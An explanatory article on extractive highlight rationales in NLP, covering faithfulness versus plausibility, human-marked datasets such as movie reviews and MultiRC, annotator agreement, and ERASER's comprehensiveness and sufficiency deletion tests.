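# Extractive highlight rationales in NLP: how they are built, where they are used, and their limits

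## What a highlight is and what it is meant to explain

In natural language processing (NLP), a highlight is a subset of a text's words that a person or program gives as the reason for a decision about the text. The decision might be that a film review is favorable, or that a candidate answer to a reading-comprehension question is correct. Much of the literature calls a highlight an extractive rationale, because every word in it comes from the text. Developers use highlights to look for errors in a model, and people affected by a decision can use them to dispute it.

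Suppose a model reads the invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and predicts that it is positive. The prediction comes with the last three words, "acting is superb", marked. Models read text in units called tokens. Each of the nine tokens here is a whole word, though real models often split rare words into pieces. Writing 1 for each marked token and 0 for each unmarked one gives the mask 000000111. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) define a highlight h of an input x with n tokens as a list of n ones and zeros. The highlighted text, h ⊙ x, consists of the tokens of x at the positions where h is 1. Nine tokens allow 512 different masks, including the empty and full ones. A mask alone only records which tokens are marked, so the definition also requires an interpretation, namely that the marked text was important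 to the decision.

The classifier's output does not include such a claim. A text classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to 1. For the review it might return 0.92 for positive and 0.08 for negative (invented figures), and its prediction is the class with the larger number. Neither number identifies any words in the review. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that produce highlights, writes the probability that model m gives to class j on input x as m(x)<sub>j</sub>. A highlight of a model's decision has to explain the prediction the model made, even if that prediction is wrong. If the classifier had called this review negative, the interesting highlight would be the words that led to the mistake, perhaps "plot is thin".

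### Three questions behind one marking

Someone who sees "acting is superb" marked could take it to mean that these words justify the label to a person, or that they are enough for the model to predict "positive" without the rest of the text. They could also take it to mean that the model used these three words when it was given all nine.

The answers can differ. "Superb" alone is probably enough for most sentiment classifiers. A person defending the label might also want "but" in the highlight, since it shows which half of the sentence the reviewer gives more weight. And the model may have used "thin" as evidence against the label, lowering the probability from 0.99 to 0.92. Even if a highlight is enough to produce the label, it may not show which words the model used in the full sentence, because a model given only "acting is superb" is processing a different text and can predict the same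 class in a different way.

A highlight can be sufficient to support a label without being comprehensive, meaning that it includes all the evidence for the label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets of explanations, gives the example of a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer will not waste more words on it. Marking "extraordinarily horrendous" gives a sufficient highlight, but not a comprehensive one, because the remaining text still reads as a negative review.

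Jacovi and Goldberg list eight possible interpretations of a highlight, several of which are incompatible. For example, the same mask, 000000111, could mark evidence that the model selected after making its decision, or a summary that it made first and then used to decide.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlight's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized many papers for conflating the two and pointed out that a highlight can have either without the other.

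Suppose that "but" appeared mostly in favorable reviews in the training data, and the classifier learned to answer "positive" whenever a review contains it. NLP researchers call such a feature a shortcut: it correlates with the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. For this classifier, the mask 000000111 is plausible but unfaithful, since changing "superb" to "dreadful" leaves the answer "positive". The mask 000010000, which marks only "but", is faithful but unconvincing. If a different classifier relied on words of praise for the acting, 000000111 would be faithful as well as plausible, even though the text and prediction would be the same. A reader cannot tell from the highlight which classifier produced it.

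Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge acts on it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites some experimental support for this worry, from studies of recidivism, college-admission and credit predictions in which an unfaithful explanation could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

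How to evaluate a highlight depends on whether one is measuring plausibility or faithfulness. Researchers usually measure plausibility by how much the highlight overlaps with a reference highlight marked by human annotators. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that researchers do not use reference highlights to evaluate faithfulness. Asking people whether a highlight looks faithful does not help either, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

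Explanations can help people do a task better without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the more sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights by design had nothing to do with how the model decided. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to examine the model rather than its users, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how far the probability of the model's prediction falls.

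Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so any method will depart from that reasoning on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This seems hard to dispute for highlights. A mask of nine binary digits cannot show how a model weighed "thin" against "superb", and nearly every mask would fail a strict standard.

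### Why a position in the model is not a word

It is hard to isolate what a model computed for each word because a modern encoder, the part of a model that turns text into numbers, mixes information between positions by design. The encoder starts with one vector (a list of numbers) per token. "Thin" is a complaint about a plot but might be praise for a laptop, so the vector for "thin" is of little use until it includes some information from "plot". In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, self-attention mixes this information. Each layer compares each position with all the positions available to it and sums their content, weighted by how well they match. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q and K hold the vectors being compared, V holds the content passed on, and d is the length of the compared vectors. The next layer repeats the operation on vectors that are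 already blends. By the last layer, the vector for "superb", the ninth word, can hold information from all nine words, so a score attached to that vector describes the blend.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much each input token contributes to the internal vectors of a twelve-layer version of BERT, an encoder. They ran 408 examples through the model and used gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, to attribute a share of each vector to each input token. The median share from a vector's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token was the largest contributor to 30% of the vectors.

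In the same paper, however, Brunner and colleagues used a simple trained projection to recover the token at each position from the last-layer vectors 93% of the time. A vector can evidently retain information about its own word even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) reports a low ratio of context mixing in BERT and cites the recoverability of tokens as a sign that mixing is gradual. Small amounts of mixing in each of twelve layers could add up to the totals Brunner and colleagues found, so the two papers may disagree less than they seem to. Without a trained projection, however, a vector's own word is hard to detect. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) compares internal vectors directly with the vectors of input tokens and finds that,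 from about the eighth layer on, the internal vectors are no longer easy to interpret this way.

Newer and larger models show a similar pattern. *ADAG* (2026) examines 128 randomly chosen neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which reads from left to right. It finds that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

A popular shortcut to a highlight is to read off the attention weights. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) concluded that raw attention weights are unreliable as explanations because information from different tokens mixes across layers, and they proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input tokens. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) found that attention diagrams still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token vectors or added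 noise to the attention computation. A structured-looking diagram therefore doesn't show that the weights are reliable explanations.

We can change the words of the input and watch the output, which avoids guessing what an internal position holds. But the effect of one word still depends on its neighbors. "Superb" supports a positive label more strongly in a clause that follows "but" than in "The trailer was superb but the film is not". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, under which word-by-word scores can be faithful. They report that others rely on this assumption, but decline to endorse it.

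### Heat maps and free text

A heat map gives every token a graded score where a highlight gives a yes or a no. For the review, a heat map might look like this (the scores are invented; a negative score counts against the label):

| | The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heat map | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

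Turning scores into a mask requires a selection rule, and different rules can give different masks. Keeping the three highest scores gives 000010101, "but acting superb". Keeping the three largest in absolute value gives 000100101, "thin acting superb". Neither rule gives 000000111, "acting is superb", because "is" scores close to zero. It gets into the highlight only if the marked words must also form a phrase, a requirement that serves the human reader and has little to do with what the model used.

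A free-text explanation is a justification in new words. Somebody might write of the review that "good acting makes up for a weak story". A highlight cannot express this relation, in which one thing outweighs another. Free text can also bring in knowledge from outside the input. One of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples pairs a sentence about a race dog running on the track with one about it running around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the free-text explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. A highlight can mark "track" and "yard", but the reader must supply the rest. Wiegreffe and Marasović also distinguish structured explanations, which people write under constraints such as a fixed set of inference rules.

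### How "rationale" changed its meaning

Highlights were earlier called rationales, a term first used for passages marked by people. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed that annotators who label a document should also mark the passages that significantly influenced their judgment, to give a learning algorithm hints about where to look. Their guidelines for film reviews were worded a little differently and asked for the words that would tell someone whether to see the movie. The words that influenced an annotator may not be the ones that would persuade someone else, so even a human marking is ambiguous between a cause of the judgment and an argument for it. Zaidan and colleagues described annotation as a noisy process that reflects the annotator's decision imperfectly and incompletely, and in *Modeling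 Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) built a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to mark.

The word "rationale" originally referred to a human annotator's judgment. Nine years after the first paper, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used it for a subset of the input words that a model selects. The subset must be short and coherent, and it must suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. For example, if the model gives a beer five stars for its look, it should also select the phrase about a "very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The model never sees human markings in training, and Lei and colleagues cite this as a difference from Zaidan's work.

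Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) argue against the term "rationale". They write that it has come to cover several different things, and that "rationalization" attributes to the selection a human intent that may not match what the model does. They draw on a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose participants read emotions and intentions into animated shapes. Similarly, a reader who sees "acting is superb" marked may think the model considered the plot and decided the acting mattered more. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlight", as do Wiegreffe and Marasović, while the ERASER benchmark uses "rationale". The plainer word is an improvement, though it will not stop readers from imagining that the model deliberated.

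Highlights now come from four sources. People mark them, as Zaidan's annotators did. Programs estimate how much each input token influenced a trained model's prediction, called its attribution score, and keep the tokens that score highest. Select-predict models, such as Lei and colleagues', contain a selector that chooses words and a predictor that receives only those words. Users can also ask a language model which words it relied on, but the answer is ordinary text, so someone has to match it to the input to get a mask. If the model lists "is", for example, that could be the third token of the review or the eighth.

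## Highlights marked by people in movie reviews, MultiRC and other datasets

A plausibility score based on a reference highlight depends on what researchers asked annotators to mark. In the movie reviews that Zaidan and colleagues used, annotators marked phrases that support a label. In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, annotators marked the sentences needed to answer a question, and those sentences are the reference highlight for both right and wrong answers.

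### Phrases that argue for a label

Zaidan and colleagues used 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative, that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected. Pang and Lee kept only reviews with a rather high or rather low numerical rating and based the labels on those ratings. Most of the texts still mix praise, criticism and plot description.

The guidelines asked annotators to mark words that would tell someone whether to see the movie. Annotators should provide "convincing support" for the label, but they did not have to find everything. They could skim a plot summary, and the guidelines warned that anyone rereading a paragraph to find more was probably doing too much work. The sample highlights included "the romance was enchanting" for a positive review and "don't go see this movie" for a negative one.

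One of the paper's three authors marked 1,800 of the reviews, averaging 8.55 phrases per review. This annotator started from the existing labels and marked phrases that supported them. In a positive review that reads "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", such an annotator would leave "thin" unmarked, even if it made the overall judgment close.

Marking phrases took a moderate amount of extra work. Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators. Three took roughly twice as long to label a review and mark phrases as to label it alone, and the fourth took about four and a half times as long.

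### What the markings did for a classifier

The purpose of the markings was to help a classifier learn from fewer reviews. Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM), which here gives every word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A total above zero means a positive prediction. Let x<sub>i</sub> be a list of 17,744 numbers that records which vocabulary words occur in review i, let y<sub>i</sub> be its label (+1 or −1), and let w be the list of weights. Training looks for weights that put each review on the correct side of zero with some margin:

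w·x<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 − ξ<sub>i</sub>

The slack ξ<sub>i</sub> is the amount by which a review may miss the margin, at a cost.

To use the markings, Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each training review, deleting one marked phrase from each copy. They called these copies contrast examples. A classifier that has learned the right words should be less sure of the label when it reads a copy, v<sub>ij</sub>, than when it reads the original. This gives a further requirement, where μ is the size of the drop:

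w·(x<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>ij</sub>) y<sub>i</sub> ≥ μ(1 − ξ<sub>ij</sub>)

Training then minimizes ½‖w‖² + C Σξ<sub>i</sub> + C<sub>contrast</sub> Σξ<sub>ij</sub>. The two constants set the cost of missing each kind of requirement.

Suppose "acting is superb" is the marked phrase in the nine-word review. Deleting it removes "acting" and "superb" from the list of words present, but "is" stays because it also occurs earlier. The original and the copy therefore differ by two words, and the new requirement is that the weights of those words sum to a large enough number. The classifier does not have to label the shortened review negative, which would be unreasonable for a long review with other praise in it.

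After training on 1,600 reviews, the ordinary SVM classified 88.5% of 200 test reviews correctly. The SVM with contrast examples classified 92.2% correctly, which is about seven more reviews and a third fewer errors. The test reviews were unmarked, so the classifier used markings only in training. Marking only half of the training reviews gave much of the benefit, with an accuracy of 91.7%.

These results used one annotator's markings. Zaidan and Eisner later tried four annotators, with 100 marked reviews from each, and a different method. Their training procedure looks for word weights θ that predict the labels y and also help to predict the markings r, by maximizing the product over all reviews of

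p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) · p<sub>φ</sub>(r | x, y, θ)

φ describes the annotator's marking habits. If an annotator keeps marking "superb" in positive reviews, the procedure can account for this by giving "superb" a larger positive weight. Accuracy rose for all four annotators, from 70–73% to 74–77%.

The gains are good evidence that the marked phrases contain words associated with the label, but weaker evidence of how the annotators reached their judgments. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that markings generated by a program, which don't record anyone's reasons, helped a classifier just as much as human ones.

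### Sentences that locate an answer

MultiRC's reference highlights, by contrast, began as a kind of quality control. In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that a reader can answer only by combining several sentences. They took 871 paragraphs from news, fiction, science textbooks and other sources and had crowd workers write questions about them. To encourage meaningful questions, they also asked the workers to give a correct answer to each question and list the sentences needed to reach it. They discarded questions that needed fewer than two sentences or more than four. Each highlight came from one person, the worker who wrote the question.

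Other workers then saw the question with just one of the listed sentences and said whether they could answer it. Khashabi and colleagues kept a question only if no single sentence was enough for a majority of these workers, which left 5,825 questions. This check did not test whether the listed sentences are sufficient together, and the workers who did the final check saw the whole paragraph. Together, the listed sentences do seem to be sufficient in most cases. When Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, showed people only the listed sentences for 100 candidate answers, the majority verdict was correct for 87.

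Each question's author chose the sentences before three other workers wrote the candidate answers. Those workers wrote as many correct and incorrect answers as they could think of. A question has 5.44 candidates on average, of which 2.58 are correct.

For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues turned each candidate answer into a separate instance, which combines the answer with its passage and question and is labeled True or False. Instances from the same question share the sentences marked for that question. The conversion produced 32,091 instances from 539 passages, about sixty per passage.

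Jain and colleagues print an instance with the question of what the only difference is between a reflection in a mirror and the actual image. The candidate answer, "It is exactly the same", is labeled False. According to the passage, the image in a reflection is reversed, so if you wave at a mirror with your right hand, the reflection waves back on the same side, but with its left hand.

A reader can use these statements to reject "It is exactly the same". If a second candidate were "It is reversed", the reader would accept it because of the same statements, and the instance would have the same reference highlight with the label True. The marked sentences depend on the passage and the question, but the label also depends on the candidate, so someone who saw the marked sentences without the candidate could not work out the label. With the movie reviews, the label is often easy to work out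 from the highlight, since "the romance was enchanting" would hardly be marked as support for a negative label.

The MultiRC highlight therefore locates evidence without justifying the label, though descriptions of the dataset can suggest otherwise. The loading script for a copy hosted on Hugging Face calls the marked sentences an explanation "justifying the classification". In a sample instance there, the question is which objects are in or on Allan's desk, and the candidate answer "Eraser" is labeled False. The marked sentences, which begin with Allan sitting down at the desk and taking paper and ink from a drawer, show a reader where to look for the desk's contents. If the passage never mentions an eraser, the candidate is false because of that absence, which a highlight cannot mark.

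Choosing the sentences before the candidate answers are written can also leave out evidence for a correct answer. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a passage about play among young mammals, with a question about what human children learn from games and sports. One correct candidate, that they learn to follow rules and work together, combines the passage's twelfth and thirteenth sentences. Another, that they learn skills they will need as adults, closely follows the second sentence. A question writer thinking only of rules and teamwork could have answered the question fully and still left the second sentence unmarked.

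### The two datasets compared

The table describes both datasets as they appear in ERASER, with one row from Jain and colleagues. Cohen's kappa measures agreement and equals 1 when the markings are identical and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

| | Movie reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Positive or negative, for a review | True or false, for a candidate answer |
| Instances (training / validation / test) | 1,600 / 200 / 200 | 24,029 / 3,214 / 4,848 |
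| Mean document length | 774 tokens | 303 tokens |
| What annotators marked | Words and phrases | Whole sentences |
| Mean length of a marked piece (training) | 7.7 tokens | 21.5 tokens |
| Share marked in training data, from DeYoung and colleagues | 9.35% | 17.4% |
| Share marked, from Jain and colleagues | 31% | 18% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.712 | 0.728 |
| Basis for kappa | Two hired annotators for each of 96 reviews, each compared with the majority vote | Markings of 99 documents by the benchmark's research team, compared with the existing ones |

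The two shares for MultiRC agree, but those for movie reviews differ by a factor of three. For a review of average length, one share gives about 70 marked tokens and the other more than 220. The papers probably counted different markings. Jain and colleagues describe highlights on the validation and test reviews, and DeYoung and colleagues collected new, more thorough markings for some of those reviews. The choice of markings affected later experiments, because Jain and colleagues used the average human share to decide how much text their models could select, which they set at 30% for movie reviews.

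### Partial and exhaustive marking

Zaidan and colleagues let annotators stop once they had made a convincing case, so the highlights may be sufficient without being comprehensive. The missing evidence does no harm when researchers use the highlights as hints for training, but it is a problem when they judge explanations against them as if they were complete.

Two common scores for a model's highlight are precision, the share of the model's tokens that the annotator also marked, and recall, the share of the annotator's tokens that the model also marked. If an annotator marks only "superb" in the nine-word review and a model marks "acting is superb", the model's precision is one third and its recall is 1. If a more thorough annotator marks "but" as well as "acting is superb", the same highlight has a precision of 1 and a recall of three quarters.

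DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in part of the data. They hired two fluent English speakers to mark the 200 test reviews, which took about five minutes per review. In the validation data, highlights cover 7.45% of the text in 150 reviews with the original kind of marking, compared with 19.10% in 50 reviews with exhaustive marking. Annotators asked to mark all the evidence marked more phrases (about 12 per review instead of 8), and their phrases were nearly twice as long.

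When annotators mark exhaustively, recall measures whether a model found all the evidence that people found, rather than just the phrases that an annotator happened to choose. But if annotators mark only the test reviews exhaustively, a model that imitates the training highlights learns to mark sparingly and is then compared with annotators who tried to mark everything.

DeYoung and colleagues did not collect new highlights for MultiRC, whose existing ones they consider more or less comprehensive by default. Those highlights may be less complete than that, because each question's author listed the sentences before other workers wrote the candidate answers. The most direct support for a candidate answer can be in other sentences, as in the passage about play.

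### Clinical trials, fact checking and sentence pairs

Exhaustive marking made an even larger difference for Evidence Inference, a dataset of full-text medical articles about randomized controlled trials. Given a treatment, a comparison treatment and an outcome, a model has to decide whether the article reports a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant effect. The articles average 4,761 tokens, and the original highlights cover only 1.34% of the training text. One relevant passage from a long article can still help someone check a result, even if the article contains others.

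DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals to mark all the relevant passages in 125 articles. Each article took 31 minutes and cost $13 on average. In the validation data, the number of marked passages rose from about 1.3 to 5 per question, and the share of the text they covered rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. DeYoung and colleagues expected experts to agree closely but did not test this, since only one professional read each article.

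In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a model compares a claim with source texts and labels it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The highlight consists of the sentences that support or refute the claim. ERASER contains 110,190 of these claims but leaves out the "not enough information" class, which highlights suit poorly because they can only mark text that is present, not show that information is missing. Annotator agreement on FEVER is the highest in the benchmark, with a kappa of 0.854, but it was measured on only 24 documents.

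Annotation rules can also link a highlight to its label in ways that have little to do with meaning. Each e-SNLI instance has a premise and a hypothesis. The premise may imply the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Annotators had to mark at least one word of the premise for implication and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis. A highlight with no words from the premise must therefore belong to a neutral pair. If a model learns to imitate these highlights, the position of its marks can reveal the label.

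### How far annotators agree

Counting the tokens on which two annotators agree would give a flattering result, because most tokens are unmarked. Two people who each marked a random tenth of a text would agree on about 82% of it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

In this formula, p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of tokens on which the annotators agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each marked the same number of tokens at random. Suppose one annotator marks "acting is superb" in the nine-word review and another marks those words and "but". They agree on eight of the nine tokens, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.89. One marked three tokens and the other four, so p<sub>e</sub> is (3/9)(4/9) + (6/9)(5/9), or 0.52. Kappa is 0.77, a little above the values for movie reviews and MultiRC.

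DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement in their datasets as substantial or better. For movie reviews, however, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own vote. With two voters, a majority presumably means that both marked the token. This fits their finding that, on average, an annotator marked 98.9% of the majority's tokens, but only 69.3% of the annotator's tokens were in the majority. If so, about three in ten of the tokens that one annotator marked were not marked by the other, and comparing the two directly would probably give a kappa below the reported 0.712.

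For MultiRC, kappa measures agreement between researchers and the crowd workers who wrote the questions. It varies more across documents than it does for movie reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.268 compared with 0.135. This may be because annotators marked whole sentences in MultiRC, so leaving out one sentence changes the marking of about twenty tokens at once.

Much of the disagreement between annotators of movie reviews is about how much to mark. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, the least thorough annotator marked an average of 5 phrases per review and the most thorough marked 11. At least one other annotator had marked some part of 91% of the least thorough annotator's phrases and 76% of the most thorough annotator's. This measure of agreement was lenient, since one shared word was enough.

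A few disagreements were about what the text meant. One annotator wrongly classified some reviews as negative and marked parts of four phrases that another annotator had marked as support for a positive label. One of these phrases begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", which can support either label. The highlights show that the phrase mattered to both annotators, but not which half each found more important.

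Annotators also have personal styles. Zaidan and Eisner fitted a model of marking habits to each of four annotators and used the models to predict markings on new reviews. For every annotator, their own model predicted best or tied for best. Annotators often began or ended highlights at punctuation or at the end of a major phrase, which can bring in words such as "is".

A majority vote discards such differences, along with any evidence marked by only one person. Zaidan and Eisner's method can keep them. If two annotators disagree about a review's label, the method can still learn favorable words from the one who marked praise and unfavorable words from the one who marked criticism. This seems preferable for training, but it does not produce a single reference highlight for scoring models, so researchers who need one still have to decide whose markings to use.

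### What a human marking leaves open about a model

Even if annotators agreed perfectly, their highlights would not show which words a particular model used. In control experiments, Zaidan and colleagues trained one ordinary SVM on reviews with every marked phrase removed and another on the marked phrases alone. Both did worse on complete test reviews than an SVM trained on complete reviews, but the one trained on unmarked text did better than the one trained on marked phrases. Part of that difference may come from length, since a handful of phrases is quite unlike a full review. Still, the unmarked text contained enough evidence to learn from, and a classifier trained on complete reviews can use all of that evidence.

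Overlap with a reference highlight therefore does not measure faithfulness, and in MultiRC it can be perfect even when the model's answer is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly labels "It is exactly the same" as a correct answer to the mirror question, perhaps because the passage says that the person in the mirror "looks just like you". If the model highlights exactly the reference sentences, its overlap score is perfect, because MultiRC uses the same reference sentences for a question's true and false candidate answers. The score would be the same whether the model misinterpreted those sentences or did not use them.

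## Deletion tests on models that read the whole text

Researchers can extract a highlight from an ordinary classifier, which reads the whole text, by giving every token an attribution score and using the scores to choose which tokens to keep. They can then test the highlight by deleting either those tokens or the rest of the text and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class falls.

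### Three ways to score a token

Attention scores are weights that the model already computes to make its prediction. The classifier that DeYoung and colleagues trained on most ERASER datasets turns the tokens into vectors with BERT and a second network, then takes a weighted sum of the vectors. The weights add up to 1, and each token's weight becomes its score. The scores can't be negative, so they can't show that "thin" counts against a positive label. A plain transformer computes many sets of weights across its layers, and Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, point out that there is no one specific way to turn them into a score per token.

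Gradient scores use the rate at which the output would change with each number in a token's vector. A program combines these rates into one score per token, either by adding them up, which keeps a sign, or by taking the length of the vector they form, which discards the sign. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, and deleting a word is a large change. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, averages the gradient at many points between an uninformative input and the real one. Averaging over 50 points takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient, and Madsen and colleagues found that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile.

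LIME scores words using only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of the text, leaves random words out of each, and records the model's probability for every copy. It then fits a linear formula, p ≈ w₀ + Σ w<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>, where z<sub>i</sub> is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitted weight w<sub>i</sub> is the word's score. If copies that contain "superb" get much higher probabilities than copies that don't, "superb" gets a large positive weight. LIME can take hundreds or thousands of runs of the model for one text, and its formula gives "but" the same contribution whichever other words are present.

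### From scores to a highlight

The simplest conversion keeps the k highest-scoring tokens. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. For the heat map shown earlier, k = 3 gives "but acting superb".

Another rule keeps the contiguous span of k tokens with the highest total score. Here that span is "acting is superb", which scores 0.66, compared with 0.29 for "but the acting". A single span can't cover two separate pieces of evidence, which matters more in a long review than in a nine-word one. FRESH, a select-predict model by Jain and colleagues, trains on highlights derived from scores like these.

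### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

With m(x)<sub>j</sub> again as the probability of the predicted class j, r as the highlighted tokens and x∖r as the text without them, DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = m(x)<sub>j</sub> − m(x∖r)<sub>j</sub>

sufficiency = m(x)<sub>j</sub> − m(r)<sub>j</sub>

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full example review (the figures are invented). The probability is 0.35 when the highlight is deleted, leaving "The plot is thin but the", and 0.85 when only the highlight, "acting is superb", is kept. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

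A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. A sufficiency of 0.05 means that the model's confidence in its prediction drops by just 0.05 when it reads only the highlight. Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when deleting the highlight makes the model more confident, which would be odd if those words had been the reason for the prediction.

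Both scores depend on how much text the highlight covers. Marking the entire review gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, so methods can only be compared fairly if their highlights have the same length. But the result then depends on the length chosen. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also rank all the tokens by score and repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. For a movie review of average length (774 tokens), that means deleting from about 8 to 387 tokens.

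DeYoung and colleagues call the averaged scores the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If the probability fell by 0.01, 0.06, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.46 at these five sizes, the mean would be 0.18. Their printed formula would give 0.15 because it has a sixth term, presumably for the text with nothing deleted. Either way, the average can be modest even when the probability falls sharply at the 50% mark.

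### ERASER's results

DeYoung and colleagues used each method to score the input tokens for the same trained classifier, and also assigned random scores for comparison. They measured agreement with human markings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the score cutoff is lowered. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of tokens that people marked.

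| Scores from | Movies: human agreement | Movies: comprehensiveness | Movies: sufficiency | MultiRC: human agreement | MultiRC: comprehensiveness | MultiRC: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

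Attention agrees best with the annotators on both datasets and LIME agrees least of the three methods, but the order reverses on comprehensiveness. On MultiRC, deleting the tokens that attention ranks highest lowers the probability by 0.036 on average, barely more than deleting random tokens, while deleting LIME's top tokens lowers it by 0.213. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness here, even between highlights of the same model, because the method that overlaps most with human markings picks the tokens that affect the output least.

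The size of LIME's lead needs careful interpretation, because LIME computes its scores by removing words and measuring the change in probability, which is nearly what the test does. According to Lyu and colleagues, deletion tests rest most fundamentally on the implicit assumption that explanations based on deletion are the truth against which to judge other kinds. Attention and gradient scores therefore start at a disadvantage.

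The reversal also doesn't occur on every dataset. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME had both the best agreement with people and the best comprehensiveness. On the movie reviews, LIME and attention had almost the same sufficiency. The MultiRC classifier was not very good at its task, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.655, compared with 0.970 for movie reviews. LIME's negative sufficiency on MultiRC means the classifier was on average more confident when it read only LIME's selections than when it read the whole passage.

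### Text unlike anything in the training data

The fragment "The plot is thin but the" is out of distribution for a classifier trained on complete reviews, because none of its training texts break off mid-sentence. The fall from 0.90 to 0.35 might be due to the loss of "superb" or to the way this particular classifier responds to a fragment.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is usually put too weakly. They argue that, for a single trained model, removing the words clearly caused the fall, but readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On an input unlike the training data, the output also depends on the model's random initialization and on settings the designer chose, which readers don't expect to affect a highlight.

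Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary. To test a word's importance, a program replaces it with BERT's mask token and compares the model's outputs. Because each input is a single word, the comparison always uses the output for a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in the sentiment training. That output could be almost anything, and every importance score depends on it.

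Hase and colleagues then measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, ten times each on short movie-review texts and on sentence pairs. They removed the same random 20, 50 or 80% of tokens in five ways and compared the resulting accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they substituted the mask token or blocked the model's attention to the removed positions. Deleting the tokens, as in ERASER, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the movie-review texts by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Replacing the tokens' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did. Since each comparison removed the same words, these differences come from the form of the damaged text rather than from lost evidence.

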